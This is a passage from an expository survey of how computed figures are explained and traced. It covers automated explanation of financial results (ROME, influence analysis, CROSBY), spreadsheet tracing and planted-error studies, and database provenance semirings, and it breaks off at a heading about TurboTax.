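Dhaliwal also found that people used the fewest explanations when they agreed with the system very strongly or hardly at all, and the most when they were in between. A user who strongly agrees is therefore unlikely to look at the reasoning, even though mistakes that match the user's own expectations are the hardest to notice. A user who strongly disagrees may dismiss correct advice without finding out why the system gave it. Displaying the reasoning automatically would put it in front of both users, though they might still not read it.

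### Can users tell when the advice is wrong?

In *Artificial Intelligence in business I*, O'Leary reports a 1992 test by Barbro Back, who had built an expert system for Finnish tax problems. Students solved 53 percent of 120 problems correctly with a textbook, and 98 percent of 96 problems with the system. This large improvement does not by itself show that the students could detect errors, because a student who copied every answer from a nearly perfect system would do just as well as one who understood the answers.

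Explanations can raise users' accuracy while making them worse at detecting errors. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a system gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 90. Users accept 60 percent of its advice without explanations and 80 percent with them, and in both conditions they accept right and wrong advice at the same rate. Assume that rejecting correct advice always leads to a wrong decision, and that rejecting wrong advice leads to a correct one. Users would then make 58 correct decisions without explanations and 74 with them, but they would reject only 2 of the 10 wrong recommendations instead of 4.

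| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, out of 90 | 54 | 72 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 58 | 74 |

Users make 16 more correct decisions with explanations, but they catch only half as many of the system's mistakes. If an experiment reported only the number of correct decisions, the explanations would look like a success. To measure error detection, experimenters have to include advice they know is wrong and report separately how often users accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. For a calculation, they should also vary where the error is. A careful reader can find the mistake in a trace that shows 0.4 × 500 = 250, but a trace that correctly applies an outdated rent cap looks the same as a correct one.

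Detecting errors also depends on the user's own knowledge, and relying on a system may prevent people from acquiring it. Arnold and colleagues (2018) review several studies of this problem, which they call deskilling. In one, novices who learned a task with a knowledge management system did better than others while they had it, but significantly worse once the experimenters took it away. In another, auditors from firms with more restrictive audit software were worse at identifying business risks without the software than those from firms with less restrictive software. Arnold and colleagues add that people who come to depend on a system may be unable to recognize when it is not working properly.

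Their own experiment tested whether explanations could counteract this. During a three-day training course, 67 novice accounting professionals worked through six simulated client engagements of increasing difficulty. Some saw explanations automatically, and others had to ask for them. The explanations changed as the novices gained experience. Novices organized their knowledge more like experts if they saw explanations automatically, or if their screens followed the way experts organize the subject. This is evidence of better understanding, which should help people find mistakes, but the experiment did not test whether they found any.

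More recent work still focuses on reliance. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) examined how auditors use evidence from human or computer specialists. When the explanation was less specific, auditors thought about the evidence less and showed signs of algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. A vague explanation can therefore lead auditors to reject good advice for a reason unrelated to its quality.

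Consumers are in a weaker position than auditors. Ioannou, Tavalaei and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Explainability In AI-Driven Financial Decision Making* that many users of AI in financial services lack the expertise to judge its advice, so they rely on the explanations that come with it. A convincing explanation of a wrong figure may be worse for them than no explanation. Spreadsheet researchers have measured error detection more directly, by planting mistakes in a model and counting how many the inspectors find.

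## Financial planning models: explaining why a figure changed

People who read company accounts usually want to know why a figure differs from last year's result or from the budget. The explanation has to show which differences between the two calculations mattered. Tracing this year's profit backward is not enough, because last year's profit was also calculated by subtracting costs from revenue. Researchers began to automate such explanations in the 1980s with financial planning models, sets of equations that link a company's prices, sales and costs to its profit.

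*Self-Explanatory Financial Planning Models* (Kosy and Wise, 1984) begins with the president of a battery company who has just received the results for 1973. Sales rose 20 percent from the year before, but profits did not rise with them. Kosy and Wise treat a planning model's equations as knowledge from which a program can generate an explanation. Their work was part of a project called ROME, which grew out of a study of long-range planning at a large American computer firm. According to *Knowledge-Based Support Systems for Long Range Planning* (Kosy and Dhar, 1983), the software of the time could take over the clerical work of planning but could not help managers judge whether a plan was credible.

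### How ROME chose what to mention

Hamscher (1992), in *Model-based reasoning in financial domains*, illustrates ROME's procedure with a company whose revenue rises 20 percent while its profit falls 1 percent.

| | Last year | This year | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Cost of goods | 800 | 981 | 181 |
| Other expenses | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| Profit | 100 | 99 | |

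A program could print only the subtraction for each year. Hamscher calls that shallow, because the question is why profit fell while revenue rose. Printing the subtraction also gives every item equal weight. Other expenses grew by 20 percent, the same rate as revenue, while the cost of goods grew by almost 23 percent, so an analyst would talk about the cost of goods.

ROME measured the effect of an item by restoring its old value and leaving the other items at their new values. With last year's cost of goods, this year's profit would have been 1,200 − 800 − 120 = 280 instead of 99, so the effect is 181. ROME then reported only the items with the largest effects, in this case revenue and the cost of goods.

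The effects in the table have no sign, which is a weakness because revenue appears as the largest effect on a fall in profit even though it pushed profit up. Caron and Daniels (2005), in *General Model for Automated Diagnosis of Business Performance*, criticize Kosy and Wise for not strictly separating the causes of a change from the factors that worked against it. They write that this sometimes gives counterintuitive results and can leave out significant causes. Feelders (1989), in *Knowledge-Based Support for Managerial Diagnosis*, describes a system by Courtney and colleagues, from the same period as Kosy and Wise's, that did separate causes from counteracting factors. It could report that some variables had contributed to a problem and that others had kept it from being worse. But it accepted only linear relations, so it could not handle even price times quantity.

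### Because and despite

Feelders and Daniëls (2001), in *A general model for automated business diagnosis*, set out a formal method, which Daniels and Caron later extended. Every explanation has the same form: a figure is higher or lower than in the reference case because of some causes, despite others. The reference case supplies a value for every variable in the model. For an equation y = f(x₁, …, xₙ), the influence of one variable is

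inf(xᵢ, y) = f(reference values, with xᵢ at its actual value) − reference value of y

Only xᵢ moves. ROME did the reverse, starting from the actual case and moving one variable back.

The method then builds the explanation in four steps:

1. Compute the influence of each variable on the right-hand side of the equation for y.
2. Call a variable a contributing cause if its influence has the same sign as the change in y, and a counteracting cause if it has the opposite sign.
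3. Keep the smallest set of contributing causes whose joint influence reaches a chosen fraction, typically about 0.85, of the joint influence of all the contributing causes. Filter the counteracting causes in the same way.
4. Repeat the procedure for each contributing cause that is left, if the model has an equation for it. Do not go any further into counteracting causes or causes that the filter removed.

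In Hamscher's example, the contributing causes are the cost of goods (−181) and other expenses (−20). The cost of goods makes up 90 percent of their total, so other expenses are left out. The explanation is that profit fell, despite higher revenue, because the cost of goods rose. Repeating the steps produces a tree of causes, with the figure being explained at the root. The tree covers the part of the dependency graph that is significant for one comparison.

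### A price cut and its missing 20

A small invented firm shows the arithmetic. It cut its price, sold more and earned less.

| | Reference case | Actual case |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 9 |
| Quantity | 100 | 120 |
| Revenue (price × quantity) | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Cost | 800 | 950 |
| Profit (revenue − cost) | 200 | 130 |

Profit fell by 70. If only revenue had changed, profit would have been 1,080 − 800 = 280, so the influence of revenue is +80. If only cost had changed, profit would have been 1,000 − 950 = 50, so the influence of cost is −150. The two influences add up to −70. Cost is the contributing cause of the fall, and revenue is the counteracting cause.

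The same method does not give an exact breakdown for revenue. With only the price changed, revenue would have been 9 × 100 = 900, an influence of −100. With only the quantity changed, it would have been 10 × 120 = 1,200, an influence of +200. These influences add up to +100, but revenue rose by 80.

The missing −20 comes from the 20 extra units. The influence of quantity values them at the old price of 10, but the firm sold them for 9, so it received 20 less. The influence of price leaves out this loss because it applies the price cut only to the original 100 units. ROME's measure includes the loss twice, once in the effect of putting back the old price (−120) and once in the effect of putting back the old quantity (+180), so the two effects add up to only +60.

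The 20 results from both changes together, so any rule that assigns it to one of them is a convention. Textbook variance analysis, which accountants use to split the gap between budget and result into price and quantity parts, usually assigns the joint amount to price and so reports −120 for price and +200 for quantity. *Automated explanation of financial data* presents the explanation method as an extension of this practice. Shapley values would split the joint amount equally, giving −110 and +190.

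### When influences add up

Influences are certain to add up to the whole change only if the equation is additive, meaning a sum of terms that each depend on one variable, and the reference value of y is what the equation gives for the reference inputs.

Many accounting equations are additive, since totals are sums of their parts. For products such as revenue, the gap is small if the changes are small. If the firm had lowered its price by 0.50 and sold 10 more units, the gap would have been 5 instead of 20. For larger changes, Daniels and Caron rely on a weaker property. If raising a variable always moves y in the same direction, the sign of that variable's influence does not depend on the other variables, although its size does. For example, a price cut reduces revenue whether the firm sells 100 units or 120.

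Even the sign of an influence can be misleading when a value passes through zero. Suppose a firm makes 1 on each unit and sells 100, and the next year it loses 1 on each unit and sells 200. Changing only the quantity has an influence of +100 on profit. But at a loss of 1 per unit, each extra sale reduced profit.

Caps cause a different problem, which matters for taxes and benefits. Suppose a household's maximum award is the smaller of its rent and the scheme's rent cap, and both rise from 600 to 700. The maximum award rises by 100. If only the rent or only the cap had risen, the maximum award would have stayed at 600. The method therefore assigns zero influence to both the rent and the cap, and finds no cause for the increase. ROME's measure assigns 100 to each. For rules with caps and thresholds, a program probably needs to test combinations of changes as well as single ones.

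The second condition often fails when the reference case is an average. For example, if one shop sells 100 units at 10 and another sells 50 units at 20, average revenue is 1,000, but the average price of 15 times the average quantity of 75 is 1,125. A third shop with exactly average price and quantity would appear to be 125 above the norm, and the formula would give both variables an influence of +125, though neither differs from its reference value. Daniels and Caron note that analysts sometimes adjust the reference values to make them consistent. Sums do not have this problem, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

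### How top-down tracing hides the price cut

The method starts from the invented firm's profit and finds that cost contributed to the fall while revenue worked against it. It doesn't trace revenue any further because revenue is a counteracting cause, and it stops at cost because the model has no equation for cost. The resulting explanation is that profit fell because cost rose, despite higher revenue. This leaves out the price cut, which took away 100.

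A price cut can also be left out of the explanation entirely. If the firm had lowered its price to 8 and sold 125 units, revenue would have stayed at 1,000. With zero influence, revenue would not appear in the tree, and neither would the price cut beneath it. Daniels and Caron call this cancelling out, and they call a significant variable beneath an insignificant one a hidden cause. In their example, a good first half-year partly offsets a bad second one, so an analysis that starts from the annual total misses both.

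Their remedy, look-ahead, substitutes lower equations into higher ones before computing the influences. Replacing revenue with price × quantity gives

profit = price × quantity − cost

For the original figures, the influences on profit are now −100 for price, +200 for quantity and −150 for cost. The contributing causes are cost and price, with a joint influence of −250. Cost alone accounts for only 60 percent of that, so the filter keeps both. The explanation is now that profit fell because cost rose and the firm cut its price, even though quantity rose.

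The analyst chooses how many levels to look ahead. Substituting all the way down to the inputs guarantees that every significant cause appears, but removes the intermediate totals that make an explanation easy to follow. Daniels and Caron therefore add the newly found causes to the existing tree instead of replacing it.

### A fashion shop in the Dutch statistics

Daniels and Caron tested look-ahead on data from Statistics Netherlands, which surveys more than 5,000 retail and wholesale companies a year. Their model has 19 equations and 81 variables on several levels, with the result before tax at the top. They used 2001 data from 69 medium-sized fashion shops and divided every figure by the shop's number of full-time employees, so that larger shops would not look more successful because of their size. The reference case was the group average.

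The program first flagged unusual shops, meaning those with results more than 1.645 standard deviations from the average. It found five on the high side and four on the low side. This is a loose test, since about 7 of 69 shops would fall outside these limits by chance if the results were normally distributed.

One of the high shops, anonymized as the ABC-company, had a result of 61.75 per employee against an average of 11.30. The basic method attributed 90 percent of the difference to the operating result and dropped the other three components, including the financial result, which had an influence of only 3.88. One level down, it attributed the difference in operating result to the shop's higher operating revenue (+20.86) and lower operating costs (+24.76).

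Looking ahead one step changed the tree. The small financial result consisted of financial revenue about six times the average, with an influence of +9.33, and financial expenses more than twice the average, with an influence of −5.44. Operating revenue and operating costs now made up about 81 percent of the total contributing influence, less than the required 85 percent, so financial revenue became a contributing cause too. Financial expenses became a counteracting cause.

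An analyst would probably want to know that a clothing shop earns and pays that much on its finances. But the result depends on the threshold. At 0.80 instead of 0.85, operating revenue and costs would have been enough, and the list of contributing causes would not have included financial revenue. The published test also compares only two outputs of the same program for a single shop, and doesn't show that analysts who read the longer tree reach better conclusions.

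### The answer depends on the reference and the equations

Compared with last year, the invented firm's higher quantity raised its profit and its higher cost lowered it. Suppose the firm had budgeted for a price of 9, a quantity of 130 and a cost of 1,000, which gives a profit of 170. The actual profit of 130 is 40 below this budget. Price has an influence of zero because the budget already included the price cut. Quantity has an influence of −90 and cost has an influence of +50, the opposite signs from the comparison with last year. Both explanations are correct, but the reader needs to know which reference case each one uses.

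Feelders lists four kinds of reference that managers use: past results, plans such as budgets, the expectations of other people such as superiors, and outside figures such as competitors' profits. Caron and Daniels discuss the drawbacks of the two most common, past results and industry averages. A comparison with the past shows only whether things got better or worse, and a company with falling returns may still be doing better than its industry. If the comparison goes back too many years, the economy may have changed too much for it to be meaningful. Industry averages mix firms of different sizes and accounting methods, and they are a poor target for a company that is already above average.

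The choice of equations matters just as much. In the example, cost is an input, so all of its increase counts as a separate cause. But the firm also made 20 more units. If its costs vary entirely with output, cost is quantity times a unit cost, which was 8 in the reference case and about 7.92 in the actual case. The explanation then changes again, because the extra units raise cost and the lower unit cost partly offsets that rise.

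| Equation for profit | Contributing causes | Counteracting causes |
|---|---|---|
| revenue − cost | cost −150 | revenue +80 |
| price × quantity − cost | cost −150, price −100 | quantity +200 |
| quantity × (price − unit cost) | price −100 | quantity +40, unit cost +8 |

With the last equation, the price cut is the only cause of the fall, and costs improved slightly. All three equations give the right profit in both cases, so arithmetic alone cannot settle which explanation is better without knowledge of how the firm's costs behave.

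An equation does not establish causes. Feelders points out that equations are symmetrical, while their users read them as going from cause to effect. Profit = revenue − cost can be rewritten as cost = revenue − profit, but nobody thinks that profit causes cost. A variable's influence is also calculated with the other variables held fixed, which may be unrealistic. The firm probably sold 120 units because it had cut its price, so "+200 from quantity" does not describe what would have happened at the old price. Hamscher describes an earlier version of Daniels and Feelders's work that could represent such links, for example that sales volume rises with advertising and falls with price.

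### CROSBY: looking for causes outside the accounts

These methods all explain one known figure by other known figures. Published accounts contain revenue but usually not the number of units sold or the price of each, let alone the demand for the product. Hamscher, who worked at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, built a program called CROSBY to look for explanations among such unobserved variables. He calls this diagnosis, by analogy with finding the faulty component in an electronic circuit.

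In Hamscher's example, the only observation is that gross profit (revenue minus the cost of goods) has fallen. The hidden variables are volume, unit price and unit cost. The first version of CROSBY worked with directions of change and proceeded as follows:

1. Each hidden variable starts with a probability of 0.95 of staying the same, 0.03 of rising and 0.02 of falling.
2. For each possible combination of changes, the program follows the equations forward to see what would happen to gross profit.
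3. It sets the probability of the observed fall at 1 if the equations make the fall certain, at 0 if they rule it out, and at one third if gross profit could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.
4. It multiplies this by the starting probability of the combination and ranks the results.

Among the possible explanations for the fall in gross profit, a rise in unit cost ranked first and a fall in unit price second, because either one alone makes gross profit fall. Changes in volume ranked lower. If the user then learned that revenue had been steady, the rise in unit cost would be the only one of these explanations left.

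A fall in volume ranks low partly because of a defect in the method. If a company makes money on each unit, selling fewer units must reduce its gross profit. CROSBY reasoned only about the direction of changes, so it could infer that revenue and costs would both fall, but not which would fall by more. Wise and Kosy (1985), in *Model-Based Evaluation of Long-Range Resource Allocation Plans*, had already argued that reasoning with quantities can handle counteracting effects that arithmetic on directions cannot. Hamscher adds that the first version could not tell a large change from a small one. He also doubts that experts can estimate the chance of a change in volume any better than the chance of a change in revenue.

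He then built a version that used ranges of numbers, along with predictions based on financial ratios, past trends and competitors' results. It treated each reported figure as an unobservable true value plus an error, which could range from an understatement of more than 10 percent to an overstatement of more than 10 percent. The program could therefore explain a strange figure by suggesting that it was false, which a trace cannot do if it takes its inputs as given.

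Hamscher tested this version on MiniScribe, a disk drive maker whose managers overstated revenue from 1986 to 1988, partly by shipping boxes of bricks. In early 1988 the company appeared to be increasing its revenue and margins while comparable manufacturers had poor sales and growing inventories. Given various combinations of figures from MiniScribe and six close competitors, CROSBY usually found with high confidence that MiniScribe's revenue for the first quarter of 1988 was overstated. The fraud was already public knowledge, and a test on one known fraud does not show how often the program would flag an honest company that was doing well. A later version, described in *Explaining Financial Results* (Hamscher, 1994), could also explain why it ranked one interpretation above another. Hamscher tested it on a small technology company and its competitors, more than ten divisions of a large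 company, and a group of large banks, but it remained a prototype that nobody had put into use.

### From planning models to dashboards

The influence method is better suited to business databases, which store a figure such as sales by product, region and month so that users can break it down in any of these ways. *Explanation of Exceptional Values in Multi-dimensional Business Databases* (Caron, 2013) adapted the method to such data and tried it on company finances, vehicle crime and supermarket sales. Total sales are the sum of sales in each region, so the influences add up exactly. They can still cancel, and a large rise in one region can hide a large fall in another.

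Askala (2020), in *Explanatory analytics in business dashboards*, a master's thesis that Caron supervised, used Python to build the influence method into Power BI, Microsoft's dashboard software. According to the thesis, dashboards usually show, for example, that gross profit dropped sharply in December, but leave the analyst to search through regions and products for the reason. Askala compared the influence method with two others from different fields. Both use ratios and present their results as tables, while the influence method uses the absolute difference and presents its results as a tree. One of the two also combines ratios with the size of the change.

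Most of the business experts Askala interviewed preferred absolute differences, because ratios brought in insignificant explanations. If a product's sales go from 1 to 3, they have tripled, but the company's profit hardly changes. The experts also preferred visual forms such as the tree, because they could take in the information faster. Like many of the ratings in the experiments with auditors, these preferences are opinions about usefulness. Askala did not measure whether the experts found the right cause more often. A similar question arises in tax software when a refund changes after the user enters a new fact, and Intuit, which makes TurboTax, has patented a method for explaining such changes.

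## Spreadsheets and databases: following a value back to its sources

A spreadsheet already contains a dependency graph, with an arrow for every cell reference in a formula. Suppose a caseworker sets up the household benefit in Excel, with the maximum award in cell B10, the reduction in B11 and the award in B12, calculated as =MAX(0, B10-B11). If she selects B12 and clicks Trace Precedents, Excel draws arrows to it from B10 and B11. Each further click goes back one level, and the fourth reaches the wages.

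This works for 14 values on one sheet. For *Supporting Professional Spreadsheet Users by Generating Leveled Dataflow Diagrams*, Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen (2010) interviewed 27 analysts at Robeco, a large Dutch asset manager. The analysts used Excel for an average of three hours a day, and a typical spreadsheet lasted more than five years and was used by 13 analysts. Seventy percent of the interviewees had trouble understanding spreadsheets that colleagues gave them. They most often wanted to know how the worksheets were related and which cells the formulas referred to.

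Excel's arrows were the only tool the analysts had for tracing dependencies, and Hermans and colleagues give three reasons why the arrows fall short. They become unreadable once they start to cross, the user has to switch them on cell by cell, and they don't show dependencies between worksheets, which the analysts asked about most often.

### Diagrams with levels

Hermans and colleagues wrote a program, GyroSAT, that draws the whole graph but hides most of it until the user asks. It works in six steps:

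1. Mark each cell as a formula, as data (a cell that some formula refers to), as a label or as empty.
2. Group touching non-empty cells into rectangular blocks.
3. Name each data or formula cell after the labels at the edges of its block. In a sheet of exam results, cell C4 becomes "exam Richard Griffin".
4. Draw a node for each data cell and two for each formula, one for the operation (such as AVERAGE) and one for its result, and add arrows for the references.
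5. Replace the cell addresses in the diagram with the names.
6. Put the nodes inside their blocks, and the blocks inside their worksheets.

The user first sees only the worksheets, joined by arrows that are thicker where more formulas link them. Opening a worksheet shows its blocks, and opening a block shows its formulas. Selecting a formula reduces the diagram to the nodes connected to it, much like a program slice.

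When Hermans and colleagues showed the diagrams to the same 27 analysts, 21 thought the diagrams could benefit their work. The researchers then watched nine real handovers, in which someone explained a spreadsheet to a colleague, an auditor or a programmer who was going to replace it. The largest workbook had about 503,000 filled cells and 38,000 formulas. The three people explaining spreadsheets to colleagues had called their spreadsheets uncomplicated beforehand, but all of them found unexpected links and asked more than once where some data came from. One auditor said the diagram "leads me straight to the fishy parts".

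The handovers also exposed gaps in GyroSAT. It ignored program code embedded in the spreadsheet, and it drew a long formula as a single operation, which hid the steps inside it. Two of the three auditors wanted to see the outside files and databases that the spreadsheet read from. The evidence for GyroSAT consists of opinions and observations from people whose complaints had shaped the tool. Nobody counted how many errors the auditors found with and without the diagrams.

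### How many planted errors do people find?

Other researchers did count errors, though with ordinary spreadsheets, by planting mistakes and asking people to look for them. *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993) had certified accountants and business students search six small spreadsheets with up to two errors in each. *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996) used a one-page spreadsheet with eight errors. *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) borrowed a procedure from software companies. Panko's students each checked a spreadsheet with eight errors, then checked it again in groups of three. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) used a three-sheet workbook with 42 planted errors and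 asked people to correct them.

| Experiment | Participants | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Galletta and colleagues, 1993 | 30 accountants, 30 business students | about 55% found |
| Galletta and colleagues, 1996 | 113 business students | about 50% found |
| Panko, 1999, alone | 60 students | 63% found |
| Panko, 1999, groups of three | the same students | 83% found |
| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | 34 students | 58% corrected |
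| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | 13 professionals | 72% corrected |

Panko's groups never found an error that no member had already found alone. They only pooled their lists, and one group left out an error in the process. If each student had had an independent 63 percent chance of finding each error, three of them together would have found about 95 percent. The groups found only 83 percent, which suggests that some errors were hard for everyone. Panko (2006) notes in *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* that pooling still helped most with the difficult errors. He adds that the students had to work for 45 minutes even if they wanted to finish early.

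Panko (2000) reports in *Spreadsheet Errors* that detection rates approach 90 percent only for typing and pointing slips in short formulas, and are far lower for faulty logic, slips in long formulas and omissions.

In the 1996 experiment, which bears most directly on tracing, participants who saw only the resulting numbers did as well as those who could see the formulas. Seeing the formulas therefore did not by itself help people find mistakes, at least on a single page. Effort may matter more. Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells each person selected, and people who looked at more cells corrected more errors (R² = 0.64, or about two thirds of the variation), though this may only be because careful people do both.

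People are also poor judges of whether their spreadsheets need checking. In one experiment that Panko describes, spreadsheet developers gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that they had made an error, but 86 percent had made one.

### What a trace can reveal

Tracing is most useful for finding a wrong reference, because the arrow starts from the wrong cell. One of the errors Bishop and McDaid planted was a formula that multiplied cell F10 on another worksheet by four when it should have used F18. Five of the 13 professionals corrected it, and six more noticed a problem but entered another incorrect formula. An arrow can show that the formula uses F10, but the reader still has to know that F18 is the right source.

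A trace can also reveal a formula that someone has overwritten with a number. The cell looks normal, and the figure may be correct when it is entered, but it will not change when the inputs do. Trace Precedents draws no arrows into such a cell. Panko cites a survey of an Australian mining company that found this problem in about 30 percent of its spreadsheets.

Data that nothing uses is harder to notice, because tracing backward from a result never reaches it, but a diagram of the whole workbook shows it. *Breviz* (Hermans and colleagues, 2011), which describes the successor to GyroSAT, gives the example of a professor's grading workbook. One worksheet holds data from the university's grading system, but the diagram shows no arrows to or from it. Someone who updated that sheet might wrongly think the grades had changed. The paper suggests treating isolated sheets, loops between two sheets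 and single arrows against the general direction as signs of possible errors. In a follow-up with ten industrial case studies, *Detecting and Visualizing Inter-Worksheet Smells in Spreadsheets* (2012), such signs did reveal weaknesses in design.

A total can leave out a cost in two ways. If the total covers rows 2 to 7 and a new cost sits in row 8, the trace shows a range that stops one row short, and an attentive reader can catch it. If nobody entered the cost, the trace is complete and correct, but the total is too low. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) makes the same point about programs that scan for errors, since nothing in the sheet marks the gap when a developer forgets one of ten cost items.

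A wrong assumption is just as hard to see. Another of Bishop and McDaid's formulas compared expenses with a limit of 7,000, when the instructions on the sheet gave 70,000. Only 38 percent of the professionals corrected it, against 58 percent of the students. Bishop and McDaid suspect that the professionals understood the logic at a glance and did not check the number. A trace would have shown 7,000 with no sign that it was wrong.

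### References that move

A correct reference can also become wrong without anyone editing the formula. *Kale* (Coblenz, Yim and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when people rearrange a table. After a sort, formulas elsewhere still point to the same positions, which now hold different rows. If someone inserts a row directly above a range that a formula sums, the total leaves out the new row. Coblenz and colleagues asked five graduate students what inserting the row would do, and none answered correctly.

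Coblenz and colleagues' prototype, Kale, gives every row a permanent identifier, and a formula can refer only to single cells, whole rows or whole columns. The total of a column therefore includes any rows added later, and a reference to a row still points to that row after the table is sorted. In a study with 25 people, those using Google Sheets often introduced hidden errors while restructuring tables, and those using Kale completed the tasks correctly more often. The restriction on references may be less limiting than it seems, since Coblenz and colleagues were able to rebuild all 60 of the real spreadsheets they had picked at random.

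*Cellery* (Yim, Peechara and colleagues, 2026) lets users name groups of cells and write formulas with the names, such as Original Amount * Multiplier in a recipe. GyroSAT had to guess such names from nearby labels. Yim and colleagues found such labels in 22 of the 30 real spreadsheets they examined, but ordinary spreadsheet software treats them like any other cell. Five people tried Cellery and managed to structure their spreadsheets, but some struggled to use that structure in formulas.

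Data analysts have a similar problem in computational notebooks, where they run a program piece by piece and often overwrite a table with its next version. *NoteFlow* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an analyst who finds an impossible zero in a column about whether apps are free or paid, although no code had modified that column directly. She reruns the notebook step by step and finds that an operation meant for the column of app sizes had set entire rows to zero. The NoteFlow tool draws the successive tables as a graph, with an arrow for each transformation, and lets the user follow one chart through all of them. Tian and colleagues report that it helped in a study with 12 participants and in a month of use by two data scientists. Each node in the graph is a whole table, so the tool can show which step damaged the data but not which rows a particular figure came from.

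### Why, how and where

Database researchers have worked out methods for tracing individual rows. A database holds tables, and a query selects and combines their rows to produce a result. Suppose one table lists staff and another lists the office of each department:

| Label | Table | Row |
|---|---|---|
| x | Staff | Ana, Sales, salary 20 |
| y | Staff | Ben, Sales, salary 30 |
| p | Offices | Sales, Leeds |

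Suppose a query for the cities where staff work matches each person to a department's office and returns "Leeds". *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguished two questions about the origin of such a result, and later work added a third. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) surveys all three.

| Provenance | Question | Answer for "Leeds" |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Which source rows are enough to produce it? | x and p, or y and p |
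| How | In what ways did the query combine them? | x·p + y·p |
| Where | Which cell did the value come from? | The city in row p |

Where-provenance helps when a query copies a value. For example, if a query result lists the wrong city for an office, where-provenance identifies the cell to correct. A total has no single source cell because the query calculates it.

How-provenance contains the most detail. In its expressions, multiplication means that the query used rows together, and addition means that it had alternative ways to derive the result. Gatterbauer's course slides, *Principles of scalable data management*, explain how to read the expression 2r² + rs. The result has three derivations, two that use row r twice and one that uses r and s once each. Why-provenance lists the rows involved but not how many times the query used them.

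### Labels that work like algebra

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gave these expressions a general theory. A semiring is a set of values that can be added and multiplied under the usual laws, including that multiplication distributes over addition, but not necessarily subtracted. The database first runs the query on labels and produces an expression such as x·p + y·p. Anyone can then replace the labels with values from a suitable semiring and calculate the answer to a particular question without rerunning the query.

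In ordinary arithmetic, setting every label to 1 gives 1·1 + 1·1 = 2, the number of times "Leeds" would appear if the query kept duplicates. Setting only x to 0 gives 1, so "Leeds" stays in the result if Ana leaves. Setting only p to 0 gives 0, so "Leeds" is no longer in the result.

The values can also be security levels. Multiplication then picks the stricter of two levels, because a reader needs access to both rows. Addition picks the less strict, because either derivation is enough. If Ana's row is secret and the other two are public, x·p is secret and y·p is public, so the result is public. Green and colleagues showed that calculations on uncertain data, on duplicate rows and on why-provenance follow the same general pattern. They wanted the method for a system in which organizations share data, to help decide which results to trust and what to remove after a deletion.

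### A total with labels

Totals need an extra step because a sum depends on every row. One could list the total for every possible set of rows. For two salaries, 20 and 30, the list has four entries (0, 20, 30 and 50), but for 20 salaries it has more than a million.

Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, instead keep the sum unfinished, with each amount attached to the label of its row. The total of the two salaries is

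20·x + 30·y

Setting both labels to 1 gives the ordinary total of 50. Setting x to 0 gives 30, the total without Ana's row. Setting x to 2 gives 70, the total if the table listed Ana twice by mistake. To correct her salary to 25, one changes the 20 and leaves x unchanged.

In the formal notation, the terms are x⊗20 and y⊗30. The tensor product ⊗ keeps labels and amounts separate, since a label may stand for something like "secret", which can't be multiplied by 20. The same construction works for counts, maximums and minimums. An amount can also depend on several rows. For example, *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) attaches the label t₁·t₅ to an amount of 100, so the amount counts only if both source rows are present.

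If Ana and Ben both leave, the expression gives 0, but a database would normally drop Sales from a list of totals by department instead of showing a total of zero. The Sales row in the result therefore carries its own label, δ(x + y), which is 0 if no source row remains and 1 if at least one does.

Comparisons are harder to trace than sums. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen begin with queries that add last, and need a more general method for queries that then compare the total with another value, as benefit rules often do. If the household's income is 1,800·x + 200·y, where x labels the wages and y the other income, the award depends on whether that sum exceeds the threshold of 1,500. It does if both labels are 1 and does not if x is 0, so the program can't settle the comparison until the labels have values.

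Like a spreadsheet trace, the expression also omits any row that nobody entered. If a third employee is missing from the staff table, 20·x + 30·y still shows how the total was computed, but the total is wrong.

### What the records cost

Storing labels takes space. The sum of a million salaries is one number, but its labeled version has a million terms. Combining tables can add even more terms. If the sales department has 1,000 staff and ten offices in Leeds, "Leeds" has 10,000 derivations, one for each pair of employee and office. Factoring helps here, because (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀₀)·(p₁ + … + p₁₀) contains the same information in 1,010 labels, but not every expression can be shortened this much.

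A system can also work out provenance either during a query or afterward. In what Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan call the eager approach, the database does extra bookkeeping during the query and stores the provenance with the result. Every query takes more work, but an explanation is ready when someone asks. In the lazy approach, the database stores nothing extra and works out the provenance afterward from the query, the input and the output. This avoids the extra work for results that nobody questions, but, like recalculating an old award, it is possible only if someone has kept the original input.

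Some systems get a trace almost as a by-product of how they calculate. *Does SRL Pave the Road to Explainable Reasoning?* (Maes, Tam and colleagues, 2026) presents two engines for the same rule language. One extends an existing query system and records no provenance for its conclusions. The other works backward from goals for some rules, as MYCIN did, which produces proof trees. This second engine was two to six times faster, mainly because it avoids the query system's overhead. The comparison does not isolate how much time the trace adds, but it suggests that other design choices can affect speed more.

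For a benefit like the household's, the overhead is small whichever approach one takes. Each award has four inputs and six derived values, and the parameters need storing only once. A scheme with a million households would add ten million numbers a month, or about 80 megabytes at eight bytes each.

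## TurboTax and the IRS Fact Graph: explaining a tax return

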